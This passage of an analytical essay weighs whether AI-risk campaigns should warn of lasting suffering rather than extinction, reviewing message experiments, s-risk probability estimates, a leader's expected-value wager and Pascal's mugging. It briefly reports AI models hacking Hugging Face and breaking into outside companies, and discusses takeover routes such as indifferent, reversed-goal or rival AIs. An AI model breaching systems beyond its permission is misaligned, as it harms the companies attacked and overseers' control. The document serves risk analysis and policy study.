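- **Willingness to share climate information on social media.** Gloom won easily, with an increase of 12.1%.
- **A tedious task that paid for real trees.** Participants searched through numbers for an even first digit and an odd second one, and every page they finished, up to eight, planted one tree. No intervention beat the control group, and gloom appeared to reduce the number of trees.

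Fatigue may partly explain the tree-planting result, because the interventions that reduced planting also took the longest and the tree task always came last. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, but five other interventions now seemed to increase planting.

The result for policy support matters more here, since a campaign for a halt seeks a policy. The gloomy message did not reduce support on average, but it did among people whose initial belief in climate change was very low to moderate. This finding is less secure than the averages because the researchers estimated initial belief statistically instead of measuring it beforehand. Still, these doubters most closely resemble the people the suffering framing is meant to reach, whom existing warnings have not convinced. Gloom made even committed doubters more willing to share, so a campaigner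 who judged a frightening AI message by how far it spread could easily miss that it was reducing support for a halt.

### Belief in hell

Miller's argument relies on the historical power of hell, and psychologists have tried to measure that power today. Shariff and Rhemtulla (2012), in *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates*, used surveys of 143,197 people in 67 countries. Countries where more people believed in hell had less crime, and countries where more people believed in heaven had more, when each belief was assessed with the other held constant. The pattern appeared for eight of the ten crimes they examined, but not for kidnapping or human trafficking. The overall result held after they controlled for income, inequality, religious attendance and ten other variables.

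The effect is so large that it calls for caution. A rise of one standard deviation in belief in hell went with a fall of almost two standard deviations in crime, which is enormous for social science. Belief in heaven and belief in hell tend to rise and fall together, and a regression that tries to separate them can produce large estimates with opposite signs. Shariff and Rhemtulla acknowledge that their data are correlational and describe countries, so the data can't show that the individuals who fear hell are the ones who obey the law.

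Laboratory work supports Miller less than it first seems to. In one experiment, Christians spent ten minutes writing about a forgiving God, a punishing God or something else, and then could overpay themselves for solving anagrams. Those who wrote about a forgiving God took nearly two dollars too much, while the other groups took less than 50 cents too much. Writing about a punishing God made no difference compared with writing about a neutral topic. But hardly anyone in the neutral group cheated, so there was almost no cheating for fear to prevent. The experiment suggests that thinking about forgiveness makes people cheat more, but leaves open whether thinking about punishment restrains them.

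Fear of hell may reduce crime, but hell is compatible with belief in a just world because it is supposed to punish the guilty. A superintelligence that tormented everyone would make innocent people suffer too, so the threat may trigger the denial that Feinberg and Willer described.

*The Emotional Toll of Hell* reports cross-national and experimental evidence that belief in hell lowers well-being. This matters to whether fear appeals are ethical, as well as to whether they work.

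### Tests of AI messages

When researchers have compared extinction with other AI dangers, it has usually come last. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the ones in each set most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well. Existential risk scored lowest overall, but came fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

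This method ranks messages against each other, so a message can finish last and still persuade people. People may be wrong about what would make them act. The timing also matters, because the test took place before AI models broke into outside companies in July 2026 and before Jacob Coxon resigned that September.

The researchers are also campaigners. Two work for the Seismic Foundation and one for Blue State, a campaign agency. Before presenting any results, their paper argues at length that extinction messages cannot mobilise the public. They also wrote the messages themselves. The ranking may still be right, but three weak messages about extinction would have been enough to put that theme last.

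The Seismic Foundation's own survey suggests the same. It included about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Without prompting, respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A group the foundation calls "World Guardians" was almost twice as likely as average to worry that AI would make life harder for future generations. If any part of the public is open to arguments about suffering in the far future, it may be this group, but nobody has tried those arguments on them.

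In a better-designed British trial in March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about AI harms and measured their willingness to act. Environmental damage scored highest on the trial's index, at 100, compared with 58 for job losses, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for human extinction. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial recorded actions as well as opinions.

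Job losses were the strongest theme in the American ranking, but in Britain they came well behind environmental damage. This may be because the countries differ, or because what people say worries them differs from what gets them to act. Social Change Lab isn't neutral either. In its funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised to advise AI campaign groups and listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors.

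Messages about suffering might not have done any better than messages about extinction in these tests. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why the extinction messages were weak, and only one favors suffering. People avoid reminders of their own death, and a message about pain might avoid this problem. The other two explanations are that people underestimate exponential growth and that they have trouble engaging with things unconnected to their own lives. Both apply to astronomical suffering at least as much as to extinction. The researchers admit that they have no direct evidence that any of the three operates in the case of AI.

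In their ranking, weapons of mass destruction scored higher than existential risk, though both threaten enormous numbers of deaths, possibly because people know what such weapons are and have seen pictures of what they do. If so, familiarity matters more than the size of the harm. Google searches fit this explanation. Interest in "AI suicide" rose sharply after the deaths of two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, and far exceeded interest in "AI extinction". Suffering can therefore attract public attention, at least when it has already happened to a child whose name people know.

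Messages about future suffering could tell the story of one person. For *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a team led by Tabi Ward gave 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia short stories about AI harms. Some followed a single victim and others described the same problem with statistics. All the stories raised concern, but those with a single victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story, and the only one set in the future, was about a nerve agent that an AI had designed.

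This is probably the best experimental support for the suffering framing, since a writer can follow one prisoner through years of pain, while extinction happens to everyone at once. But the study measured concern, not views on policy. Vivid personal stories also don't always work. The line that lowered the mental health theme's place in the American ranking was a first-person story about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt what was real.

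Extinction warnings change minds in some settings. Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They showed some participants headlines about catastrophe and others headlines about present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less worried about present harms (SciTechDaily, *Today's AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds*, 2025). Present harms remained the greater worry throughout.

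Longer exposure may have a bigger effect. In March 2026, 89 people answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. The attendees had chosen to come and were already worried, and there was no comparison group, so we can infer little about the public from the size of the shift. But the results do show that newcomers can come out of a long discussion of human extinction more concerned, which is evidence against the idea that people simply shut such warnings out.

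An account of a real incident can also persuade people more than a warning does. The research firm Engagious ran focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In the first round, the script argued for taking catastrophic risk seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) calls the effect on listeners sizable.

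The firm gives no figures, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the Hugging Face story may not account for all of the improvement. Still, listeners in July had lacked a reason to believe the threat, and the later script gave them one without making the threat worse. Suffering risks have no equivalent of the Hugging Face incident. The listeners also supported specific safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which suggests that a campaign can win some policies without settling which catastrophe is worst.

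A poll from September 2026 suggests that more fear may do little by itself to increase support for a pause in AI development. Politico surveyed 2,064 American adults in the days after the warnings from Coxon and others. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 63% thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted a pause. At least 15% therefore saw a moderate risk or worse without supporting a pause. They may think a pause is impossible, that China would ignore it, or that a moderate risk is worth taking. A message about torment might persuade some of those who think the risk is worth taking, but it gives the others no new reason to think a pause would work.

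### ControlAI and the British Parliament

Extinction framing has had its clearest success with politicians. ControlAI, a campaign group, warns them directly that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. With a team of three, it persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to publicly back AI safety measures. Yet only about 300 people marched in London in February 2026, in what *One year of PauseAI UK* describes as the largest protest ever to focus exclusively on the risks of AI.

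The contrast suggests that the setting matters as much as the theme. Someone taking an online test reads a sentence or two about extinction and has no chance to object. A politician in a meeting can ask how an AI could kill everyone, why anyone would build it and what Parliament is supposed to do. The last question is about efficacy, and legislators have more of it than almost anyone because they know how to sign a public statement, propose an amendment or question a minister.

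ControlAI's record is also the evidence closest to Miller's proposal, because he wants to reach elites and thinks the prospect of extinction doesn't move them. The support of more than a hundred British parliamentarians is a strong counterexample to that general claim, but legislators don't run AI companies, and Miller was thinking of people who stand to gain money and status from the race.

ControlAI's record has its own weaknesses as evidence. The group didn't randomly choose whom to meet, and politicians who agree to a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the invitation. Nobody knows how many would have signed after hearing about suffering, or about job losses. Backbenchers also risk little by giving public support, and by mid-2026 the government's own AI bill had stalled. But a campaign that switched to suffering would be giving up a message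 that has a record of persuading legislators for one that doesn't.

### An experiment that would compare the two framings

A direct test would be fairly cheap, and most of its parts already exist in other studies. It would randomly assign people to eight groups. Two would read comparison texts:

- **An unrelated text** of the same length, as a baseline.
- **A warning about jobs**, since any new message has to compete with what already works.

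The remaining six groups would come from three warnings, each in two versions:

- **Extinction:** superintelligence could kill everyone.
- **Suffering:** it could keep people alive in lasting pain.
- **Both:** it could kill everyone, and death might not be the worst outcome.

Each warning would have two versions. One would contain only the warning, and the other would add a paragraph, the same for every warning, on how governments could enforce a halt by monitoring chips and capping the computation used for training. Comparing the two versions would test Witte's prediction that a worse threat helps only when people can see a way to avoid it. The experiment should include a warning that combines extinction and suffering, because a real campaign would be more likely to add suffering to its message than to drop extinction.

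The suffering and extinction warnings need to be equally long and vivid, and both need to have living humans as victims. Otherwise, an effect of better storytelling could be mistaken for an effect of describing suffering instead of death. The suffering warning should present its outcome as less likely, because Miller and most others think extreme suffering is less probable than extinction, and the experiment should test a message that an honest campaign could use.

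The design also needs a check on whether participants are giving the answers they think the researchers want. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on support for science funding, included one that could be copied. The treatment group used an AI tool to write about how funding cuts could affect them. One control group read a moving story about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy, which made the study's purpose just as obvious. Another used the same tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

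Small effects need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

people in each group. That would also be enough to detect a rise in petition signatures from 25% to about 29.5%. If a quarter of participants drop out before the follow-up, the study would have to start with about 2,100 per group, or 16,800 in all. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people, and at that rate recruitment would cost roughly $140,000, before paying anyone to come back for later surveys.

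The sample should include extra people who doubt that AI is dangerous. People who already fear extinction are a poor test of a message, since a campaign doesn't need to win them over. The researchers should also measure participants' doubts before showing any message, which the 63-country climate trial did not do.

Miller's claim is about leaders, however, and online panels include few of them. A campaign group could test the claim by offering briefings to the roughly 7,400 state legislators in the United States, in letters that warn half of them of extinction and the other half of suffering. If 5% accepted after the extinction letter, the test could detect a rise to about 6.5% after the suffering letter. Each briefing would focus on the same risk as the letter, and the group would record which legislators later backed a halt in public. There are too few heads of AI companies for an experiment,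 so interviews may be the best way to study them.

The main outcome should be support for a specific policy, such as the Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition on superintelligence, because a general question about concern would repeat the weakness of earlier studies. Participants should also get the chance to do something that takes a little money or effort, such as giving part of their payment to a campaign or writing to a representative. The study should record willingness to share the message as a separate measure, since the gloomy climate message increased sharing but not tree planting. Two further questions would test the argument itself: whether participants believe the outcome could happen and a halt could prevent it, and what their country should do if a rival refused to stop. The second matters because Miller expects a threat of torment to reduce the desire to win the race,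 but it could easily increase it.

Before collecting data, the researchers should commit to a standard for success. A reasonable one is that the suffering message must produce more support for a halt than the extinction message does among people who began as doubters, and must still be ahead a month later. A final survey after six months would show whether any effect lasts. Half of the participants should read a rebuttal shortly before that survey, because AI companies and their allies would publish one.

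## Are the worst outcomes likely enough to carry the argument?

Miller concedes that extreme suffering is less likely than extinction, but he doesn't say by how much. The size of the gap matters because a leader has to weigh how likely such suffering is as well as how bad it would be.

### What researchers estimate

There seem to be no published estimates of how likely the worst outcomes are. When someone asked for estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Are there cause priortizations estimates for s-risks?*, a respondent knew of no public ones. In *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence* (2018), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Kaj Sotala said he thought it impossible to give a real probability because so much depends on a person's assumptions.

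*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) collects several estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe in general. The philosopher Toby Ord gave misaligned AI about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. One survey of experts found a median estimate of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, and another found an average of 18% for an existential catastrophe. These figures are several years old and don't separate death from extreme suffering.

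There are only verbal judgements of how likely s-risks are compared with extinction, and they disagree. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which exists to reduce s-risks, says in its guide that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. The careers advice group 80,000 Hours also guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction. But Sotala and Gloor call the two risks comparable in probability, and Sotala said in the podcast that some of his colleagues thought extreme suffering might be more probable than extinction.

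Part of this disagreement is about definitions. 80,000 Hours thinks the future could easily hold far more suffering than Earth has seen so far, because it could hold far more individuals. Such a future would meet Sotala and Gloor's definition of an s-risk even if nearly everyone in it were happy. Estimates that count such futures, or the suffering of artificial minds, offer little support for telling a leader that his own children may be tormented.

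Daniel gives the clearest argument that the gap in likelihood between extinction and s-risks is small. He says that anyone who worries about extinction from AI already accepts that a superintelligence could gain enormous power, and that s-risks need no technology beyond what AI safety researchers discuss. He therefore puts the burden of proof on people who worry about extinction but not s-risks. But an AI powerful enough to cause either would still need a reason to cause suffering, whereas it could kill people simply because they were in the way.

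Daniel also warns that people underestimate events without precedent, because they judge probability by how easily an example comes to mind. That is true, but extinction has no precedent either, so the bias doesn't obviously narrow the gap. The same bias can also make people overestimate a risk when a vivid story gives them an example. Daniel's talk opens with such a story, an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man breaks the will of a copied human mind by making it live through months of solitary confinement in a few seconds.

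### Why an indifferent AI would probably kill

Most goals an AI might have are not about people. An AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would need energy and raw materials, but it would have no use for human pain. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that such an AI could kill everyone just by using up the sun's energy, without needing anything from their bodies. It could also harvest the living world, which contains plenty of energy.

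There is reason to doubt that the AI would make people suffer. An AI that cared about people even slightly might let them survive, since Earth holds a tiny part of the resources within its reach, but an AI with no interest in people would have no reason to torment the survivors. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts this reasoning and writes in its guide that most failures to give an AI human goals are unlikely to produce one that wants more suffering.

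The argument works well against Miller's scenario but less well against s-risks in general, because their victims need not be human. Nobody knows whether very simple programs can suffer. Sotala and Gloor note that if they can, an indifferent AI might create huge numbers of victims by accident, whereas it would create fewer if suffering requires a special kind of self-model.

An AI with a reversed goal is the main exception to indifference. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky considers an AI that contains a complete description of human values. If a mistake made it pursue the opposite, the result could be worse than killing everyone quickly. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a harmless precedent from 2019, when OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible.

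The precedent shows that such bugs happen. But for a bug like this to torment humanity, developers would first have to describe human values in full, which nobody knows how to do, and then fail to notice that the AI was doing the reverse. Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is to keep the full description out of the AI, so that a simple reversal could not point it towards the worst outcomes. Bugs of this kind probably add little to the total risk of those outcomes.

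### Cruel rulers and rival AIs

People who worry about s-risks mostly rely on other routes. One is a cruel person controlling an obedient superintelligence. Psychologists find that sadism tends to accompany narcissism, psychopathy and a talent for manipulation, so the Center on Long-Term Risk suspects that people who enjoy hurting others may also be unusually good at getting power. Many more people think that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and a dictator could act on that belief without being a sadist. Sotala and Gloor add that advanced technology might keep prisoners alive indefinitely, and cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that punished dissent with rituals amounting to torture.

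A tyrant using a superintelligence to inflict suffering seems much more plausible than an AI with a reversed goal, since everything in that scenario except the technology has already happened. Such a tyrant might be less cruel than history suggests, because tyrants have often used terror to get obedience from soldiers, workers and rivals, and one with a superintelligence might need nothing from them. The remaining motives would be sadism and revenge, which are rarer, but cruelty driven by them would have no obvious end.

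This route is awkward for a campaign because it requires the AI to do what its owner wants, which engineers would count as a technical success. The head of a company who trusts himself more than his competitors may therefore take the argument as a reason to finish first.

The other route is conflict between AIs, which the forum respondent says researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk find the most concerning. Even very intelligent systems might fight, although fighting wastes resources and both sides would do better with a deal. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon argued that states can fail to reach such deals because they have reasons to bluff about their strength and often can't trust each other to keep a bargain. The center's guide argues that AIs could face both problems too, and that AIs trained separately might have incompatible ideas of a fair deal.

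Human suffering would enter such a conflict mainly as blackmail, so five things would have to happen: more than one AI becomes extremely powerful, at least one of them cares about people, another threatens to hurt them, the negotiation fails, and the threatening side carries out its threat on a huge scale. If each step had a 30% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 0.24%. The 30% is invented, but it illustrates how a plausible story can be unlikely when it depends on several uncertain steps.

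The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* makes the opposite calculation, pointing out that astronomical suffering could come about in many separate ways. If ten independent routes each had a 0.1% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be almost 1%. This is a good reason not to treat the total as zero. But the routes aren't fully independent, since most of those discussed here require a superintelligence and several also require software that can suffer. Some of the center's examples, such as factory farming on a cosmic scale, have no human victims and so don't support Miller's argument.

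The Center on Long-Term Risk judges the risk of the worst outcomes to be much lower than the risk of extinction, but not negligible. This seems the most defensible view, but it is vague, since both a 1% and a 0.1% chance of lasting human torment would fit it.

### The leader's wager

In *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell*, Miller imagines an ageing, selfish leader who thinks rapid progress might let him live long enough to live forever. If the worst that can happen is death, which is coming anyway, racing to build superintelligence looks attractive. Miller says that adding suffering risks makes racing a much worse bet. He gives no figures, so the ones below are illustrative. Nobody has measured what real leaders believe or want.

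Suppose the leader values dying soon at 0, an ordinary old age at 20, and a vastly extended life at 100. Waiting gives him the ordinary old age. Racing gives him a 60% chance of the extended life and a 40% chance of dying soon. The expected value of racing (the average of the outcomes, weighted by probability) is 60, which is more than 20, so he races.

Now suppose that one of those 40 percentage points is torture, which he values at −5,000. The expected value of racing becomes

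$$0.60 \times 100 + 0.39 \times 0 + 0.01 \times (-5{,}000) = 10,$$

which is less than 20, so he waits. Miller is right that a small chance of torture can reverse the decision. But the reversal is fragile, as the last two rows of the table show.

| Chance of torture at −5,000 | Value of waiting | Value of racing | Better choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 20 | 60 | Racing |
| 1% if he races | 20 | 10 | Waiting |
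| 0.1% if he races | 20 | 55 | Racing |
| 1% if he races, 0.5% if he waits | about −5 | 10 | Racing |

With a 1% chance of torture, the two options are equal when torture is worth −4,000. With a 0.1% chance, they are equal when it is worth −40,000. Such numbers are hard to interpret, but they can be translated into choices. A leader who puts torture at −5,000 would rather die than accept a 98% chance of the extended life with a 2% chance of torture. At −40,000, he would rather die than accept a torture risk of one in 400. Some people would make these choices, but few could say confidently whether they would.

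The last row of the table gives waiting a torture risk of its own, perhaps because a more reckless developer gets there first. If *p* is the chance of torture after racing, *q* is the chance after waiting, and *T* is how bad torture is, then waiting is better only when

$$(p - q) \times T > 40,$$

ignoring a tiny adjustment to the value of waiting. In the table's last row, *p* − *q* is half a percentage point and *T* is 5,000, which gives 25, so racing wins. A worse torture would favour waiting again, but only as long as *q* is smaller than *p*. If waiting is just as likely to end in torture, no description of the torture, however terrible, gives the leader a reason to wait. If it is more likely to, a more terrible description makes him keener to race.

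Researchers disagree so widely about how likely the worst outcomes are that the wager could favor either waiting or racing. If torture and death each had a 20% probability, torture would need a value of only −200 to make waiting equal to racing. That is 1/200 as severe as the value required if the probability of torture were 0.1%.

Judging by these sums, there may be an easier way to change the leader's mind than by appealing to the risk of torture. The deaths of everyone else currently count as zero. If he valued human extinction at −100, just as bad as his own extended life is good, racing would be worth 60 − 40 = 20, no better than waiting. A 1% chance of torture at −4,000 lowers the value of racing by the same amount, but counting extinction requires only the 40% chance of disaster that he already accepts. Even a completely selfish leader would wait if he came to believe that racing had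 less than a 20% chance of success. Campaigners can argue about the chance of success with evidence, such as how well safety methods work on current models, but they have no similar evidence about the 1% chance of torture.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Miller's argument depends on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast harm, and philosophers have long distrusted arguments of this form. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist. He reasoned that salvation is infinitely valuable, so any chance of it, however small, outweighs the finite sacrifices that belief requires.

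A traditional objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and one of them might punish people who believe for the sake of a reward. Without evidence about which god is more likely, the infinite rewards and punishments on each side give no reason to choose either belief or disbelief. The leader's wager has the same weakness if waiting also carries a chance of torture.

Pascal's mugging is a modern version. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to pay you back an enormous sum tomorrow. You don't believe him, but he can always name a sum large enough to outweigh your doubts. The podcast's host, Lucas Perry, used a version in which the stranger threatens to simulate 10^40 minds in torment unless you give him a million dollars. Perry thought this so unlikely that nobody would have to deal with it.

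*Pascal's mugging* on the Effective Altruism Forum describes one reply, which is that we should find larger threats less credible. If a threat to 10 times as many people is 10 times less likely to be true, the mugger gains nothing by raising the number. The reply works only if credibility falls at least as fast as the threat grows, and it isn't obvious why it always should.

Daniel argues that concern about s-risks is not Pascal's wager. Pascal relied on one religious tradition among many, he says, whereas s-risk researchers start from scientific theories and general knowledge of the world, and spread their probabilities over everything that might happen. This is a fair defence of studying s-risks but a weaker one of the leader's wager, because the general knowledge that makes extreme suffering conceivable isn't enough to determine whether its probability is 1% or 0.1%, or whether waiting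 would lower it.

### Should anyone ignore small probabilities?

Fanaticism, in this debate, is the view that a tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous outcome can outweigh any certain outcome of ordinary size. The view is hard to avoid, even though it sounds absurd. Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* and show how a series of reasonable-looking steps leads to it.

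Their reasoning can be applied to suffering. A 0.99% chance of ten years of torture is surely worse than a 1% chance of one year, since the probability has barely changed and the torture lasts ten times as long. A chance of about 0.98% of a hundred years is worse again. After 2,000 such steps, the chance is about one in 54 billion and the torture lasts 10^2000 years. If every step makes the prospect worse, this almost impossible outcome is a worse prospect than the 1% chance of one year.

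There are two ways to reject that conclusion, and both are hard to accept. One is to say that at some step a tiny fall in probability outweighs a tenfold increase in torture, a view Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. The other is to deny that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C.

Recklessness has its own problems, one of which resembles the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, so the game seems worth more than any prize it could pay, and a player who won a billion dollars should want to trade it for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas also call reckless theories "infinity-obsessed", because they rank any chance of an infinite payoff above every finite one. If a leader thought torment could last forever, racing and waiting might both count as infinitely bad.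 He could still choose whichever had the smaller chance of torment, but his whole decision would then depend on comparing two guessed probabilities.

A simple remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. This lets us refuse the mugger, and it takes into account that people can't estimate very small chances reliably. Someone who puts a risk at one in a trillion is probably more likely than that to have made a mistake in reasoning. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day.

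The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that any threshold seems arbitrary. A threshold also lets people ignore a large risk by dividing it into small ones. Anybody who followed Buffon could ignore 200 routes to disaster with a one-in-20,000 chance each, although together they come to about 1%. Small risks add up across people too. If every airline ignored a one-in-20,000 chance of a crash on each flight, there would be several crashes a day. A sensible threshold would therefore have to apply to the combined risk from all routes to disaster and everyone's decisions, which is much harder to work out.

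People act on small risks all the time. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* notes that we routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million dangers, and concludes that risks at least that likely shouldn't raise worries about Pascal's mugging. People vote at even longer odds. In the 2008 US presidential election, an average vote had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the result, according to Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin.

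By this standard, both 1% and 0.1% are far too large to ignore. If a good engineer told an airline that a new aircraft had a 0.1% chance of crashing on each flight, the airline would ground it. But the engineer could support that estimate with tests and accident records that other engineers could check. Pascal's problem seems not to apply when there are independent grounds for thinking that a risk is reasonably likely and that the proposed action would reduce it. Extinction from AI meets the first condition better than lasting torment does, although estimates of its probability are also rough.

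Baumann (2020), who works on s-risks, takes a similarly moderate position in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*. He finds it hard to argue that s-risks are so improbable that their scale doesn't matter, but he also sees a fine line between taking expected values seriously and reasoning like Pascal. He supports giving the worst cases some priority, but not exclusive attention. That justifies research and precautions, but not Miller's proposal, which relies on a small and uncertain probability to persuade people who have strong reasons to reject it.

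### What leading with the less likely outcome could cost

A legislator who hears that superintelligence could keep people in permanent agony will probably ask how likely that is. An honest campaigner would have to answer that it is less likely than extinction and that nobody has a good estimate. The legislator would then want to know why the campaigner didn't start with extinction. It would be a poor answer to say that permanent agony frightens people more, whether or not using it for that reason is also manipulative.

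AI companies could also easily reply by quoting the Center on Long-Term Risk's own view of how likely the worst outcomes are. Listeners who then felt misled might trust the campaign less about extinction too, where its case is stronger.

In 2017, Daniel considered the related worry that talk of cosmic suffering was too weird to win support. He was hopeful because ten years earlier most people had ridiculed or ignored warnings about superintelligence, or treated them as a summary of *The Terminator*, and since then Bill Gates had endorsed a book on the subject. He was right that strange ideas can become respectable when the arguments are good. But that change took about a decade, and campaigners who think superintelligence is close don't expect to have that much time.

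Some of Miller's supporting arguments would make the problem worse. He argues that anyone who accepts "quantum immortality", the idea that a person's consciousness always continues in some branch of a multiverse where they survive, should expect torture or captivity as the most likely personal outcome of an AI takeover. The arithmetic works if one accepts the premise. Suppose AI kills everyone in 98% of branches, torments people in 1% and treats them well in 1%. Someone who can only find himself in a surviving branch then has a 50% chance of torment. But the premise is a fringe interpretation of physics, and a politician who found it in a campaign's literature would have good reason to stop reading.

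Talking about an unlikely disaster doesn't always damage credibility. Nuclear regulators spend much of their time on accidents that will almost certainly never happen, and few people think they are cranks. They can explain how an accident would unfold and roughly how often to expect one, and they don't present it as the usual result of running a power station. Campaigners can at least copy that last practice by leading with extinction and presenting lasting suffering as a less likely possibility. A sceptical listener can then reject the second claim without rejecting the first.

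Nobody has measured how much trust a campaign would lose by reversing that order. Researchers could find out by comparing the two framings in an experiment and also asking participants how much they believed the speaker.

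## Would halting superintelligence reduce suffering?

Miller assumes that anyone who fears extreme suffering has a reason to slow down. In the leader's wager, this is true only if waiting carries a smaller chance of torture than racing. People who work on s-risks disagree about whether a halt would make extreme suffering less likely, and several would rather spend their time on something else.

### Is human control any better?

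In *Thoughts on AI pause* (2024), Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, questions whether a pause would reduce suffering. He agrees with campaigners that avoiding horrific AI-controlled futures is massively urgent. But the usual aim of a pause is to let safety research catch up so that humans stay in control, and he thinks human control could also lead to terrible outcomes.

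Vinding considers the worst human-controlled outcomes about as urgent to prevent as the worst AI-controlled ones. He points to the literature on human moral failings and to competition between groups, which would probably continue in a future that humans controlled. He therefore criticizes most of the debate for assuming that humanity either loses control of AI and dies out, which is bad, or keeps control, which is good. He thinks this isn't even roughly accurate.

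To show how open the question is, he cites Brian Tomasik, who co-founded the group that became the Center on Long-Term Risk and has thought about the question for many years. Tomasik gives a 52% probability that human-controlled AGI would result in less expected suffering than uncontrolled AGI.

The 52% figure is Tomasik's confidence about which future is worse, not an estimate of how much worse it would be. If the difference would be equally large in either direction, human control is worth only 4% (52 minus 48) of what it would be worth to someone who was certain it was better. But if the difference would be ten times as large in the case where uncontrolled AI is worse, human control is worth about 47% of what the certain person would expect. So a person could share Tomasik's doubt and still care a great deal about who is in control.

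Other people who worry about suffering are just as divided. In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to prioritize preventing extinction or improving the futures in which we survive, and Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) collected the comments. One participant thought both human and AI futures could contain immensely more suffering than the present world. Another, Charlie Harrison, warned that the future could be very bad if people treat digital minds the way they now treat livestock. David Mathers wrote that he had no idea which side was right, and Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written about s-risks, called this the most honest answer from an impartial point of view.

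Vinding also finds it highly uncertain whether any pause that could realistically happen would do good overall, and he thinks most advocates are overconfident that it would. He mostly states this doubt without examining it in detail, and refers readers to a critic of pauses. He thinks other work is more promising, such as research on preventing the worst kinds of AI failure, or persuading more people to take s-risks seriously. He doesn't oppose campaigning for a pause and says a reasonable person could decide to do it.

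The point about other work is good advice for the few people who specialize in s-risks. It matters much less for a government, because a senator who votes for a halt isn't choosing between that vote and a career in AI safety research.

Vinding's main argument also applies only indirectly to a halt. He and Tomasik compare superintelligence under human control with superintelligence out of control, whereas a halt, while it lasts, means no superintelligence at all. If human-controlled superintelligence is as dangerous as Vinding fears, that is a reason to doubt a short pause meant to make superintelligence controllable, but it could also be a reason to support a permanent ban.

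### The exchange between Colbourn and St Jules

The same debate week included a more detailed argument about a halt, in a written discussion between invited guests and forum users, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025). The participants included Greg Colbourn, who donates to and advocates for PauseAI, which campaigns for a global moratorium, and Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who has written about s-risks and about well-meant actions that backfire.

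St Jules holds a form of the Asymmetry, so he cares less about whether future people exist than about how well their lives go. Preventing extinction would save the billions of people alive at the time, but any descendants we have could be astronomically more numerous, so he would give priority to their welfare.

Colbourn replied that one can do both. He argued that a global moratorium on superintelligence is the most immediate way to secure humanity's survival for the next decade or so, and that it also reduces the s-risks superintelligence would create. It would keep options open too, since people could still decide, for example, not to take factory farms into space.

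St Jules granted that this seemed true. But, citing Vinding, he wasn't convinced that a moratorium was the best use of extra effort. He also wanted a fuller analysis of how a moratorium could go wrong. A pause might give more groups time to build AGI, which could make conflict between AIs more likely.

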